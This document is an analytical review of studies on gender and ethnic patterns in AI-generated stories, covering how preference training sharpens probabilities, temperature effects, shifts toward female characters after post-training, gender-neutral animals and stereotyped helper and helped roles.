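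Taori and Hashimoto repeatedly retrained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, partly on its own continuations of web sentences. They generated these with either top-p sampling at 0.9 or beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation as a whole. They counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. Toxic text stayed at 14.5% of outputs with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. Repeatedly retraining a model on its most probable text can therefore reduce a harm as well as increase one, depending on what that text is like.

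These studies didn't count characters in stories, so their evidence on gender comes from labelled photographs, and their evidence on text comes from measures of quotation marks and toxicity. Sampling also keeps proportions stable only if the model's learned probabilities match the training data. If later training has taught a model to make 98% of engineers women, it will add stories with this imbalance to the web even at a temperature of 1.

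### How preference training sharpens the probabilities

Later training could narrow the probabilities themselves. In preference optimisation, a scoring model gives each answer y a reward r(y), and the developers want a model π whose answers earn high rewards. They also don't want it to drift too far from the model they started with, π_ref. They therefore subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. Training tries to maximise

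Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The two sums can be combined into one:

−β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β))]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β). The expression is largest when that divergence is zero, so the optimum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

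with Z chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Now suppose that human raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer familiar text whatever its other merits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, represent this by splitting the reward into the true quality of an answer and a bonus for being probable:

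r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the optimum turns the bonus into an extra power of π_ref:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true(y)/β)

The last factor is the same for all answers of equal quality, so it cancels out. The new probabilities are then proportional to the old ones raised to the power 1 + α/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole answers. If α equals β, the power is 2, and a 70% majority becomes 84%, as it would at a temperature of 0.5. If β is a tenth of α, the power is 11 and the majority becomes 99.99%. This especially affects creative writing, because a request for a story has many equally good answers.

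To check that α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

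These numbers are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The estimates use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so putting 0.57 into it for a 500-word story would only be illustrative. The pairs of answers were also matched only on correctness, so raters who preferred clear writing, and didn't care whether it was familiar, could produce the same result if clear answers are more probable. A preference for familiar wording may not extend to familiar characters, since a character's gender affects only a few of the words in a story.

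GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the narrowing doesn't depend on biased raters. At the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers is their ratio before training multiplied by e^(difference in reward/β). Developers commonly set β as low as 0.001. At that value, if two answers were equally probable before training and one earns 0.1 more reward, it becomes e^100 (a 44-digit number) times as probable as the other, so in practice the model produces only the higher-reward answer. Even with unlimited computing power and excellent data, training that reached this optimum would lose the variety.

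When two answers earn equal rewards, the factor is 1, so an answer that was 15 times rarer than the other remains 15 times rarer, however small β is. Equal rewards are common when a program marks answers simply as right or wrong. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction that gives good but rare answers just enough extra reward to make all the good answers equally likely.

The word "designed" in their title is a little strong, because the KL penalty limits the narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to maximising the average reward. Without any penalty, a model does best by giving its highest-scoring answer every time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every answer that started with some probability keeps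 some. Both conclusions follow from the formula, but an answer with one chance in 10^43 will never appear in a story, so the second conclusion matters very little to readers when β is small.

The formula also allows a minority to overtake a majority. Suppose a base model writes 70% of its engineers as men, and the scoring model gives stories about women a slightly higher score but makes no other distinction. With β at 0.001, a difference of 0.00085 on a scale from 0 to 1 is enough to make the shares equal, and a difference of 0.005 raises the women's share to 98%. Nobody reading the individual scores would notice differences that small. These figures are for the optimum that training moves towards, and real training may stop well short of it.

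Typicality bias is a less likely cause of such a reversal. Sharpening, or raising probabilities to a power above 1, makes the leading answer more dominant and never changes which single answer leads. It can change which group leads, as when one common man's name overtook seven rarer women's names in the example of the engineers' first names. OLMo's base model underrepresented women in most jobs, while its fully trained version often overrepresented them. Sharpening alone could explain this only if, in many of those jobs, the stories about women were fewer overall but included more of the very probable ones. A preference for women somewhere in the later training is a simpler explanation, and sharpening could then have turned a modest majority of women into a very large one.

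Not all later training narrows the outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be more varied than the text they are supposed to match, depending on the model and the dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct either too little or too much diversity. One would expect this because supervised fine-tuning uses the same penalty for wrong predictions as base training, which rewards matching the proportions in the examples.

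### Bias and sameness as one process

Rios-Sialer attributes social bias and repetitive stories to the same process, in which models keep the common patterns in their training data and weaken the rare ones, including patterns that represent minorities. This would explain the shortage of both male nurses and unusual plots in generated text.

Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, for a very short, realistic love story about a nurse, and collected 201 stories at a temperature of 1 under each of five conditions. In one condition the model began the story freely, and in the other four it had to continue from "At the altar, the nurse and", either alone or followed by "his partner", "her partner" or "their partner". Three other models classified the nurse's gender and the kind of couple, and the scores are averages of their votes.

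| How the story began | Nurse is a woman | Nurse is a man | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely | 72.6% | 1.7% | 0% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 91.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| the same, with "her partner" | 99.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| the same, with "his partner" | 11.6% | 86.7% | 19.9% |
| the same, with "their partner" | 79.1% | 3.5% | 0.7% |

When the opening was not prescribed, the model almost always called the nurse Sarah. The effective number of genders was about 1.1 out of a possible 2 when only votes for a man or a woman are counted. Using "her partner" in the opening changed little, because the nurse was usually a woman already. Using "his partner" raised the share of same-sex couples to about a fifth, which Rios-Sialer interprets as an association between male nurses and same-sex relationships. Some stories began with "the nurse and his partner" but then introduced a man as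 the main character and made the nurse a woman he had fallen in love with.

The results show a strong default, and that the model does write the missing characters when the opening words require them. They can't show that the model exaggerated anything, because nobody knows the share of male nurses in Claude's training text or in the stories of its base model. If love stories on the web contain almost no male nurses, a model that accurately reproduced them would write almost none either.

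A single process also explains nurses and the all-male farmers in the Claude 3 Opus stories more easily than the same model's software engineers, none of whom were men. If the training text leans towards male engineers, as Dolma leans towards men for most jobs, exaggerating that lean would have produced mostly male engineers. The repeated plots and the gender shares may therefore have partly different causes, even if the same sharpening makes both more extreme.

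### Why changing the temperature does so little

If models exaggerate majorities by favouring probable words, raising the temperature should increase the share of minorities and lowering it should reduce that share. Tests on gender show little sign of this. In the study of OLMo 7B, for example, sampling settings explained very little of the variation in women's share.

That result is weaker evidence against sharpening than it looks. A lower temperature should make male-dominated jobs more male and female-dominated jobs more female, and these changes partly cancel out if an analysis pools the two kinds of job. The differences between jobs are also so large that a shift of several points within each job would explain only a small part of the total variation.

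A more important reply is that the sharpening may already be in the learned probabilities, where sampling settings can't remove it. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 adds seven points to a learned share of 70%, but less than two to a learned share of 98%. A test on a model that is already nearly certain should therefore find almost no effect of temperature. The nurse stories fit this account, since men were only 1.7% of the nurses even at a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned probabilities unchanged.

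Some temperature tests also fail to change the temperature. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, then repeated the test with the temperature set to 0. For 47 of the models, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards, the answers varied as much as before because the services ignored the setting. Where the services applied it, several lightly trained models moved a long way towards the common answers. WizardLM-2's answers became about four times as likely, on average, to match other models' answers. Temperature therefore matters when a model's learned probabilities are still spread out.

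Parikh also examined the probabilities directly in models whose developers had released copies from different stages of training. For each request, he compared about six of the most popular answers. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of the categories, against the 17% expected by chance. In the larger Olmo model, supervised fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the favourite's average share of the probability from 44% to 58%. This is sharpening, in which the ranking stays much the same but the favourite's lead grows. Because the test used one-word answers rather than characters, it shows that the mechanism exists but doesn't measure how much it contributes to gender bias.

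The same test makes it less clear what "most probable" refers to. The favourite answer was its category's most common word in general text in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers to the request for a vegetable were "potato". The favourite averaged 63% of the answers, but would have averaged 12% if the models had drawn their answers in proportion to word frequency. A model predicts what follows a particular request, and people asked for an example of a vegetable may well not say the one they mention most. How often a kind of person appears on the web will therefore not reliably predict which kind of character a model writes most often in a story.

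Users can't simply undo the sharpening by raising the temperature. If later training has squared the probabilities, a temperature of 2 would restore the original balance between male and female nurses, but it would also apply to every other word. Suppose the right word at some point in a sentence has a probability of 99%, and a hundred wrong words share the remaining 1% equally. At a temperature of 2, the chance of a wrong word rises to about 50%, so the story stops making sense long before its cast becomes more varied.

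## The view that training after the web stage changes who appears

Many recent models write mostly women in jobs where web text has mostly men. The third view attributes this to post-training, since a model that copied or exaggerated the web would write mostly men in those jobs. If that is right, the shares of men and women should change during post-training. The change should also be uneven, because the people who write the examples and rate the answers will notice some stereotypes more than others.

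### More women, in much the same order

Chen and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 by Google, OpenAI and Meta. They asked each model for a story opening and setting, with the full name of a main character who had one of 106 jobs. They ran 75 conversations per job, which produced 7,950 openings per model, averaging almost 1,400 words each. They left gender out of the request so that it wouldn't look like a test of bias.

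Women were at least 80% of the main characters in 35 of the jobs, and men were at least 80% in five. Most models made between 65% and a little over 80% of their characters women. Those averages were held down by a few jobs that stayed heavily male, and in each model's median job fewer than 20% of the characters were men. Lawyers and emergency medical workers were mostly women, though human raters consider those jobs neutral or slightly male. The six newer models that Zheng and colleagues asked for an American chief executive also favoured women.

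The ranking of the jobs changed much less than the shares did. Chen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of jobs at a time. For each pair, the rankings either agree or disagree about which job is more female, and

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Suppose human raters rank four jobs from most to least female as nurse, teacher, lawyer, carpenter. In a model's stories, women are 100% of the nurses, 90% of the teachers, 95% of the lawyers and 20% of the carpenters. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of jobs and disagree only on teacher and lawyer, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give roughly 0. Tau depends only on the order, so a model could add women to every job without changing its tau.

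| Model | Men's share compared with labour statistics, in points | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −20.0 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −14.0 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −28.4 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −17.2 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | −21.8 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | −19.0 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −22.5 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
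| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | −29.2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −17.5 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −19.5 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

All ten models follow the human ratings more closely than the labour statistics, with an average tau of 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the statistics. Ignoring ties, the models agree with the raters on about 82% of pairs and with the statistics on about 78%. The gap is small, and part of it may come from the data. The American statistics, for example, put writers and authors in a single category, while the ratings separate them, so the statistics can't rank one above the other. The finding that the old order survives is firmer, because it holds against both benchmarks.

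An earlier test suggests which stereotypically male jobs switch to female characters. Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, asked GPT-3.5 for about 30 "day in the life" stories for each of 66 jobs. Half the jobs were stereotypically male and half female, yet 66% of the main characters were women. Women made up 97% of the doctors and at least 80% of the astronauts, lawyers, dentists and research scientists. Pilots, professors and executives were split almost evenly. Butchers, carpenters, coaches and computer programmers stayed male, even more so than in the human ratings. Men made no matching gains in the stereotypically female jobs, most of which had no men at all.

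The jobs that switched are mostly prestigious ones, which also feature often in films and novels. Spillner suggests that the people who rated ChatGPT's answers knew about the stereotype of the male doctor and corrected it, but gave less thought to carpenters or hairdressers. Another possibility Spillner raises is that short stories published online may already contain many women in prestigious jobs. Prestige also matters in the Olmo 3 stories that Gadhia and colleagues collected. The odds that a worker of unspecified gender would be a woman were twice as high if the request gave the worker a university education, even within the same job.

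### Animals with no stated gender

For *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh looked for a kind of story that developers were unlikely to have corrected. They chose talking animals, partly because earlier research had found more gender bias in children's books about animals than in those about people. They gave each model a line in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere and then arrives, and asked it to continue the story in at most three sentences. They used seven animals, four places and two or three temperatures, and repeated each combination 50 times, which produced 23,800 stories from six models. They then used a program to identify the pronouns that referred to the animal.

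The animal had no gender in 57.2% of the stories, because the model either wrote "it" or kept repeating a phrase such as "the pig". The animal was masculine in 40.6% and feminine in 2.2%, or 513 stories. More than half of those 513 were about cats. The human comparison comes from an earlier survey, in which 1,327 people completed almost the same line.

| Author | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
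|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

People wrote only about animals going to a river, while the models also wrote about animals going to a farm, a kitchen and a store, so comparing only the river stories is fairer. In the models' river stories, 65.6% of the animals had no gender, 31.6% were masculine and 2.8% were feminine. The models wrote fewer masculine animals in these stories than people did, and about a fifth as many feminine ones.

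Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality erases female characters ("neutrality bites"), but judging by their numbers, neutrality seems to be only part of the cause. If the models had left out gender as often as they did in the river stories but divided the remaining animals as people do, 8.7% of all the animals would have been feminine. Leaving out gender therefore accounts for a little under half of the drop from 13.4% to 2.8%, and a stronger masculine default accounts for the rest. GPT-5.1 shows this default most clearly, since it left out gender less often than people did and still wrote hardly any feminine animals. Olmo 3, by contrast, seldom gave an animal a gender, but when it did, the split was close to the human one.

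This calculation probably understates the effect of neutrality, because the models did not apply it evenly. In the river stories, 89% of the models' cats and 99% of their birds had no gender, compared with 53% and 64% in the people's stories. Dogs had no gender in 36% of the models' stories, less often than in the people's. UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) describes an earlier count of 300 popular children's books, in which cats and birds were among the few common animals that leaned slightly female. The models left out gender most often for animals that human authors tend to make female.

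Temperature made little difference to the shares. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, this may be because services ignored the setting, as they did for such models in Parikh's tests. Gadhia and colleagues ran Olmo 3 on their own computers, over a wider range of temperatures, and found an effect on human characters. Their estimate implies that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 cuts the odds that a character is a woman by about 60%, so the share of women in a job would fall from 80% to about 61%. Sharpening at low temperatures would produce this effect wherever women are the majority.

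### Why the two results point in opposite directions

GPT-4o was tested in both experiments. Its share of men was 19 percentage points below the labour statistics when the characters were people with jobs, but its masculine animals outnumbered its feminine ones by about 14 to one. A general preference for "she" therefore does not explain why it gave more of the jobs to women.

Some of the contrast comes from the requests. Chen and colleagues required a full name, which nearly always implies a gender, and they excluded the few names that didn't. An animal needs no name and can be called "it" in English. Models seem to choose a neutral option when they have one. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) describes a test that asked models whether a girl or a boy had written phrases that gave no clue. When those were the only choices, two open models answered "girl" in 85% and 82% of cases, and a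 third divided its answers almost equally. When "can't tell" was available, most of the models chose it. This could explain why so many animals are neutral, but not why the others are nearly all masculine.

The masculine animals would be easier to explain if post-training corrected only some stereotypes. Bias researchers have studied the gender of doctors and engineers for years, but few people have checked the gender of animal characters. In the children's books, more than 90% of the wolves and frogs were male. A model that learned from such books would keep the masculine default for animals if later training didn't correct it.

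In a related experiment, Gao and Kreiss (2025, *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*) varied how much a request looked like a bias test. They gave six open models descriptions such as "a person with a moustache" and recorded the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". Some versions of the request mentioned gender or were phrased as an instruction, as bias tests often are, and others did neither. The total variation distance between matching versions was typically about 0.5, meaning that about half of the probability moved from one pronoun to another. The test-like versions raised "they" and lowered "he", while the change in "she" differed from model to model. Test-like requests may simply resemble training text in which neutral answers are common, and the researchers don't conclude that models know when someone is testing them.

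Spillner's results, however, weaken the idea of a correction aimed at familiar tests. She drew her jobs from earlier studies of gender bias in models and in people, and a correction aimed at everything on such lists should have changed the carpenters as well as the doctors, but the carpenters stayed male. A job's prestige, or public attention to the lack of women in it, fits her results better than whether the job appears in a test. The story formats could also matter. Continuing a story for three sentences is closer to what a base model does than writing a 1,400-word opening, so it may bring out more of what the model learned from web text. Finkley and colleagues did not give the models stories about people in the same format, which would have separated the effect of the animal from the effect of the request.

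### Comparing one model before and after

Chen and colleagues base their case for post-training on a comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, which had no post-training. Men were the protagonists in 82% of GPT-2 XL's stories. But GPT-4o came five years later and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), learned from images and sound as well as text. Its training text was also newer and may have contained more stories about women. GPT-2 XL's stories may also be a different kind of text, because a base model doesn't answer requests. Post-training could explain the difference between the models, but almost any other change between 2019 and 2024 would explain it equally well.

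A better test compares copies of a single model from different stages of its training. Thaler and colleagues found the swing towards women in OLMo 7B this way, and Gadhia and colleagues made a more detailed comparison with Olmo 3 7B. They had the base model and the copy from each of the three later stages write stories about workers in 15 jobs, for a total of 9,600 stories. The prompts did not specify the workers' gender.

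The results are given as odds, meaning the number of women for each man. Compared with the base model, the odds of a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. In a job where half of the base model's characters are women, women's share would rise to 70%, 73% and 76% at these stages. Where only 10% are women, it would be 26% after reinforcement learning. Differences between jobs remained large, and the odds of a carpenter being a woman were less than a hundredth of those for an artist.

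These results support the view that post-training adds women, but with two complications. First, the base model already wrote more women than expected from labour statistics in nearly all of the 84 jobs that the researchers checked before choosing their 15, so post-training increased an existing lean towards women. Second, the base version of OLMo 7B had leaned towards men, so something changed between the two generations before post-training. Newer web text may partly explain this change, since it includes stories written by earlier assistants.

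The wording of the requests is another possible reason. Thaler and colleagues gave their base model short sentence openings, while Gadhia and colleagues described a story that would fill in missing details, such as gender. Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender can change the pronouns a model uses.

Wording also complicates the comparison between stages. The base model received a description of the planned story and its first words, such as "The carpenter is", while the three later copies received an instruction to write the story. The largest increase in the odds, from 1 to 2.31, therefore coincides with a change of wording. Comparisons among the later copies are cleaner because they all received the same request, but the odds rose by only about a third between them, and the margins of error are wide (1.72 to 3.11 after supervised fine-tuning, and 2.14 to 4.62 after reinforcement learning).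 There is therefore reasonably good evidence that post-training adds women, but only weak evidence about which stage adds them.

### Looking for the cause in the training data

If supervised fine-tuning caused the shift toward women, we might expect its examples to contain more women than men. Gadhia and colleagues searched the 2.1 million examples used for Olmo 3 and found only 7.7% more female words, such as "she" and "mother", than male ones. Most mentions of the jobs they studied leaned male. They conclude that neither finding can explain the shift.

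Their search may have missed the relevant text, though. To find the gender attached to each job, they classified the users' requests in the examples, but supervised fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to produce the answers. A user who asks for a story about a doctor often mentions no gender, so the answer has to supply one. If the example answers contain many stories about female doctors, a count based on the requests would not show it.

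A small number of stories could also have a large effect. Hamilton and Mimno traced the names that recur in generated fiction through Olmo 3's training data. "Elara", normally a woman's name in these stories, appears about once per million words in the fiction from the web, 108 times per million in the fiction used for post-training, and 1,221 times per million in the stories that the four models generated. A model that has learned a stock heroine can put her into many jobs, which would raise the number of women without anyone intending it.

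### Did developers intend it?

None of the three story studies cites a developer's statement that it trained a model to write more women or to leave out gender. Chen and colleagues infer an effort to correct old imbalances from the outputs. Finkley and colleagues describe the idea that neutrality is a deliberate tactic as speculation, and Walsh told UW News that with largely proprietary models, "we can only poke at them from the outside". Finkley and colleagues also quote the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who noticed in 2024 that models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided giving characters a gender and inferred from these outputs that the pattern was "almost certainly" the result of deliberate changes.

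OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) also compares models before and after reinforcement learning, but it examines whether a chatbot's replies differ in stereotyped ways when the user has a man's or a woman's name. A language model rated how harmful the stereotypes were in replies from four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and the ratings improved after reinforcement learning in every task the researchers selected. This shows that later training can reduce a gender bias in OpenAI's models. It doesn't show that the company chose a target for the share of women in stories, since a chatbot could treat all its users alike and still make every doctor a woman.

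Even without a target, a scoring model that rates stories about women very slightly higher could be enough to cause a shift towards women. But public scoring models don't consistently favour women. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports tests of 16 of them on sentences about people at work that differ only in gender. Six gave higher scores to the male versions, four gave higher scores to the female versions, and six showed no clear preference. On a separate test of stereotypes, 12 of the 16 favoured the stereotyped sentence and none favoured its opposite.

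The second result fits the survival of the old ranking of jobs, because training with such a scoring model would do little to remove it. The first is harder to reconcile with the stories. All ten models Chen and colleagues tested wrote fewer men than the labour statistics would predict, but scoring models biased in different directions should have led some of them to write more. The commercial developers may use scoring models whose biases are more consistent. Otherwise, the high share of women must come from something else the models have in common, such as similar example answers or text written by earlier assistants.

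## Does a balanced cast remove the stereotypes?

Suppose a model writes 100 stories in which one pupil tutors another, and half of the 200 pupils are white and half Latino. The cast would be balanced by the standard of equal shares even if every tutor were white and every struggling pupil Latino. Similarly, counting the women who now appear in so many job stories doesn't show whether the stories stereotype them. Only studies of how characters are portrayed can show whether a balanced cast removes the stereotypes.

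### Who helps and who needs help

For *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues collected 500,000 stories of up to 100 words from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2026, but the models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios set in the United States: 15 at school, 15 at work, and 20 between friends, siblings or partners. Each scenario had a neutral version and an unequal one. In one scenario, the neutral version has an American student who excels in science class, and the unequal version has an American star student who mentors a struggling one. No request mentioned gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

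They inferred ethnicity from first names, using the probability that someone with a given name belongs to each group. A group's share is the average of these probabilities over all *n* characters:

p(group) = (1/n) Σ P(group | name)

Each Maria, for example, adds 0.723 to the Latino total. This avoids assigning each name to a single group, but it can't detect people whose names are also common in other groups. That may be part of why the researchers found no distinctively Native American names.

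In the neutral stories, between 71.0% and 84.1% of the characters were white, depending on the model and the setting, and no other group exceeded 13.2%. The white share was typically a quarter to a third higher than in the US census. Middle Eastern and North African characters appeared in work stories about a fifth as often as expected from the researchers' population estimate.

Other groups became more common in the unequal stories, but mostly as the person who needs help. These are the counts for some common names in the school stories, over all five models:

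| Name | Neutral stories | Star student | Struggling student | Struggling, as a share of unequal roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 | 35% |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 | 36% |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 | 97% |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 | 99% |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 | 84% |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 | 100% |
| Priya | 0 | 52 | 21 | 29% |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 | under 1% |

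The neutral stories contain 21 Sarahs for every Maria, while the unequal stories contain only 1.2. Nearly all of the Marias in the unequal stories are struggling students, so the cast is more balanced because of the stereotype. You could not see this from a count of names alone. Amari and Priya are exceptions, but they appear as star students only in stories from PaLM 2.

The design probably exaggerates the effect of power, because every unequal request calls the helper American and mentions the helper first. The models may reserve the names Sarah and John for main characters, or treat "American" as meaning white, regardless of who helps whom. Maria is about as rare in the neutral stories as among the star students, which fits that explanation. Requests that put the struggling student first, or called that student American, would separate these causes. Whatever the cause, Maria still appears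 in the stories almost only as someone who needs help.

### Combinations of gender and ethnicity

Shieh and colleagues summarise the roles with a subordination ratio, which is a group's share of the characters who need help divided by its share of the helpers. A ratio of 1 means the group has the same share of both roles. For Asian women the ratio was 0.45 at school but 3.75 at work, so they were often star students but seldom senior colleagues. For Asian men it was 7.70 at school and 0.86 at work, the latter too close to 1 to count as a difference. A single ratio for all Asian characters, or for all women, would combine these opposing results and could be close to 1.

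White characters almost always had a better role available to them. White women were strongly over-represented among the star students (0.25) and white men among the helpers at work (0.69). In comparisons of same-gender characters whose names were strongly associated with one group, Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern or North African characters were more often the ones in need in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting, gender and group, while white characters were more often in need in one of 30.

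Some published ratios are very large. In Claude 2.0's school stories, Latino boys were over 1,300 times as likely to be struggling students as star students. Ratios this large arise when the number of star students is close to zero, so a few more stories could change them substantially. They are good evidence that such characters almost never got the better role, but the exact multiples are unreliable.

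In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has recently moved from Mexico and needs John's help in Spanish class, although Spanish is her first language. In another, Jamal is an unemployed father of three, and a social worker called Sara arranges food for his family and a payment plan with the power company. A story by PaLM 2 describes a new Indian employee, Priya, as grateful to John and quick to learn. No single sentence in that story is insulting, but Priya is the one being helped in all 490 of her appearances in the work stories.

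Gender and sexuality also affect who depends on whom. The man was the better-off or paying partner in 66.4% of the stories about a man and a woman with unequal finances. In all 32 stories about money that featured a non-binary character called Alex, Alex relied on a partner, though this is a small sample with only one name. Openly gay or transgender characters were rare and appeared most often as people who had lost their homes after coming out.

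### Characters from other countries

In *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities*, Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues (2026) searched the same half a million stories for characters with a stated foreign nationality or heritage. Only 210 of the 250,000 neutral stories had one. The unequal stories had 8,919 references to a person in need with foreign roots and 145 to a helper with foreign roots, a ratio of about 61 to 1. Much of that ratio comes from the request, which already made the helper American, though a model could still have written about a Mexican-American doctor.

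Comparisons between countries are more informative, because every country had the same chance in the same requests. Characters from India, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine were mostly new employees being trained by an American software developer (59.3% of their roles). Characters from a group of eight countries that includes Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya, Nigeria and Syria were mostly patients of an American doctor (57.5%). Half of the characters from Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines and Vietnam were patients of an American nurse. But 76.6% of the characters from a group of 14 mostly richer countries, such as France, Japan and Canada, appeared in stories about friends, siblings and partners. Among the helpers, 42% of the foreign nationalities were Italian, nearly always because somebody of Italian descent was teaching someone to cook.

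These differences can be expressed as an effective number of roles, like the effective number of species. Nguyen and colleagues calculated entropy (H) with base-2 logarithms, so the effective number is 2^H. Out of 150 possible roles, characters from the group that includes India had about seven, and those from the group that includes France had about 19. A wider range of roles doesn't guarantee better ones. The group with the highest figure, about 25, includes Mexico and China, and its most common role was a student struggling in a foreign-language class.

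A second experiment varied the helper's nationality. The researchers put a person from each of 195 countries in the stronger role in the 50 unequal scenarios and had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, write 30 stories for each combination. Only 172 of the 292,500 stories gave another character a foreign nationality. This happened in 21 of the 1,500 stories with a helper from the United States, and the next highest count was six, for the Netherlands. If the models were only adding a contrast to whatever nationality the request named, the counts should have been about equal across countries.

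GPT-4.1 Nano put a foreign character in need in 1.4% of its American stories, less than half the older models' rate of 3.6% among stories with unequal roles. The change of wording from "American" to "from the United States" may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues consider the newer model similar to the older ones because they compare its 1.4% with 1.8%, but the 1.8% is a share of all 500,000 older stories, half of which had no unequal roles.

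Stories about people from poorer countries still differed from other stories when those people had the stronger role. Nguyen and colleagues found that phrases such as "bustling market" and "mango tree" were distinctive of stories from the 135 countries in the Group of 77, an alliance of developing countries at the United Nations, while "final exam" and "star student" were distinctive of the rest. In one story, an insurance agent in Kabul meets a shopkeeper in a market where insurance is "a foreign concept to many". A market is a reasonable setting for a single story about Kabul, but such details become a stereotype when the same few are used to represent most of the world.

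### Stereotypes in a cast that is balanced by design

Ethnic shares vary a lot between studies. The models that Shieh and colleagues tested wrote too many white characters, while van der Linden and colleagues found too few among 1.5 million invented workers (*Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas*, 2025). Compared with labour statistics, white workers were under-represented by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were over-represented by 17 and Asian workers by 12. The two studies used tasks too different for this to count as a trend. The newer models still made each occupation less varied than in reality and exaggerated stereotypical differences between occupations. A larger overall share of Hispanic characters adds little variety when so many of them are housekeepers.

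*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in ten languages, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each request specified one of 79 traits for the main character, such as a religion, a gender or an income level, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Each model wrote one story for every combination of trait and situation in every language. This produced about 650,000 stories, with the same number for each trait. Three other models read each story and recorded whatever else it revealed about the character, such as education, job or place of origin.

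The researchers then calculated how much more common a trait *b* is among characters who were given trait *a*:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

If 5% of all characters work in finance but 15% of the Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. The team kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. To avoid deciding for themselves which were harmful, they asked 247 people in Britain, about eight for each association, whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype. They counted an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

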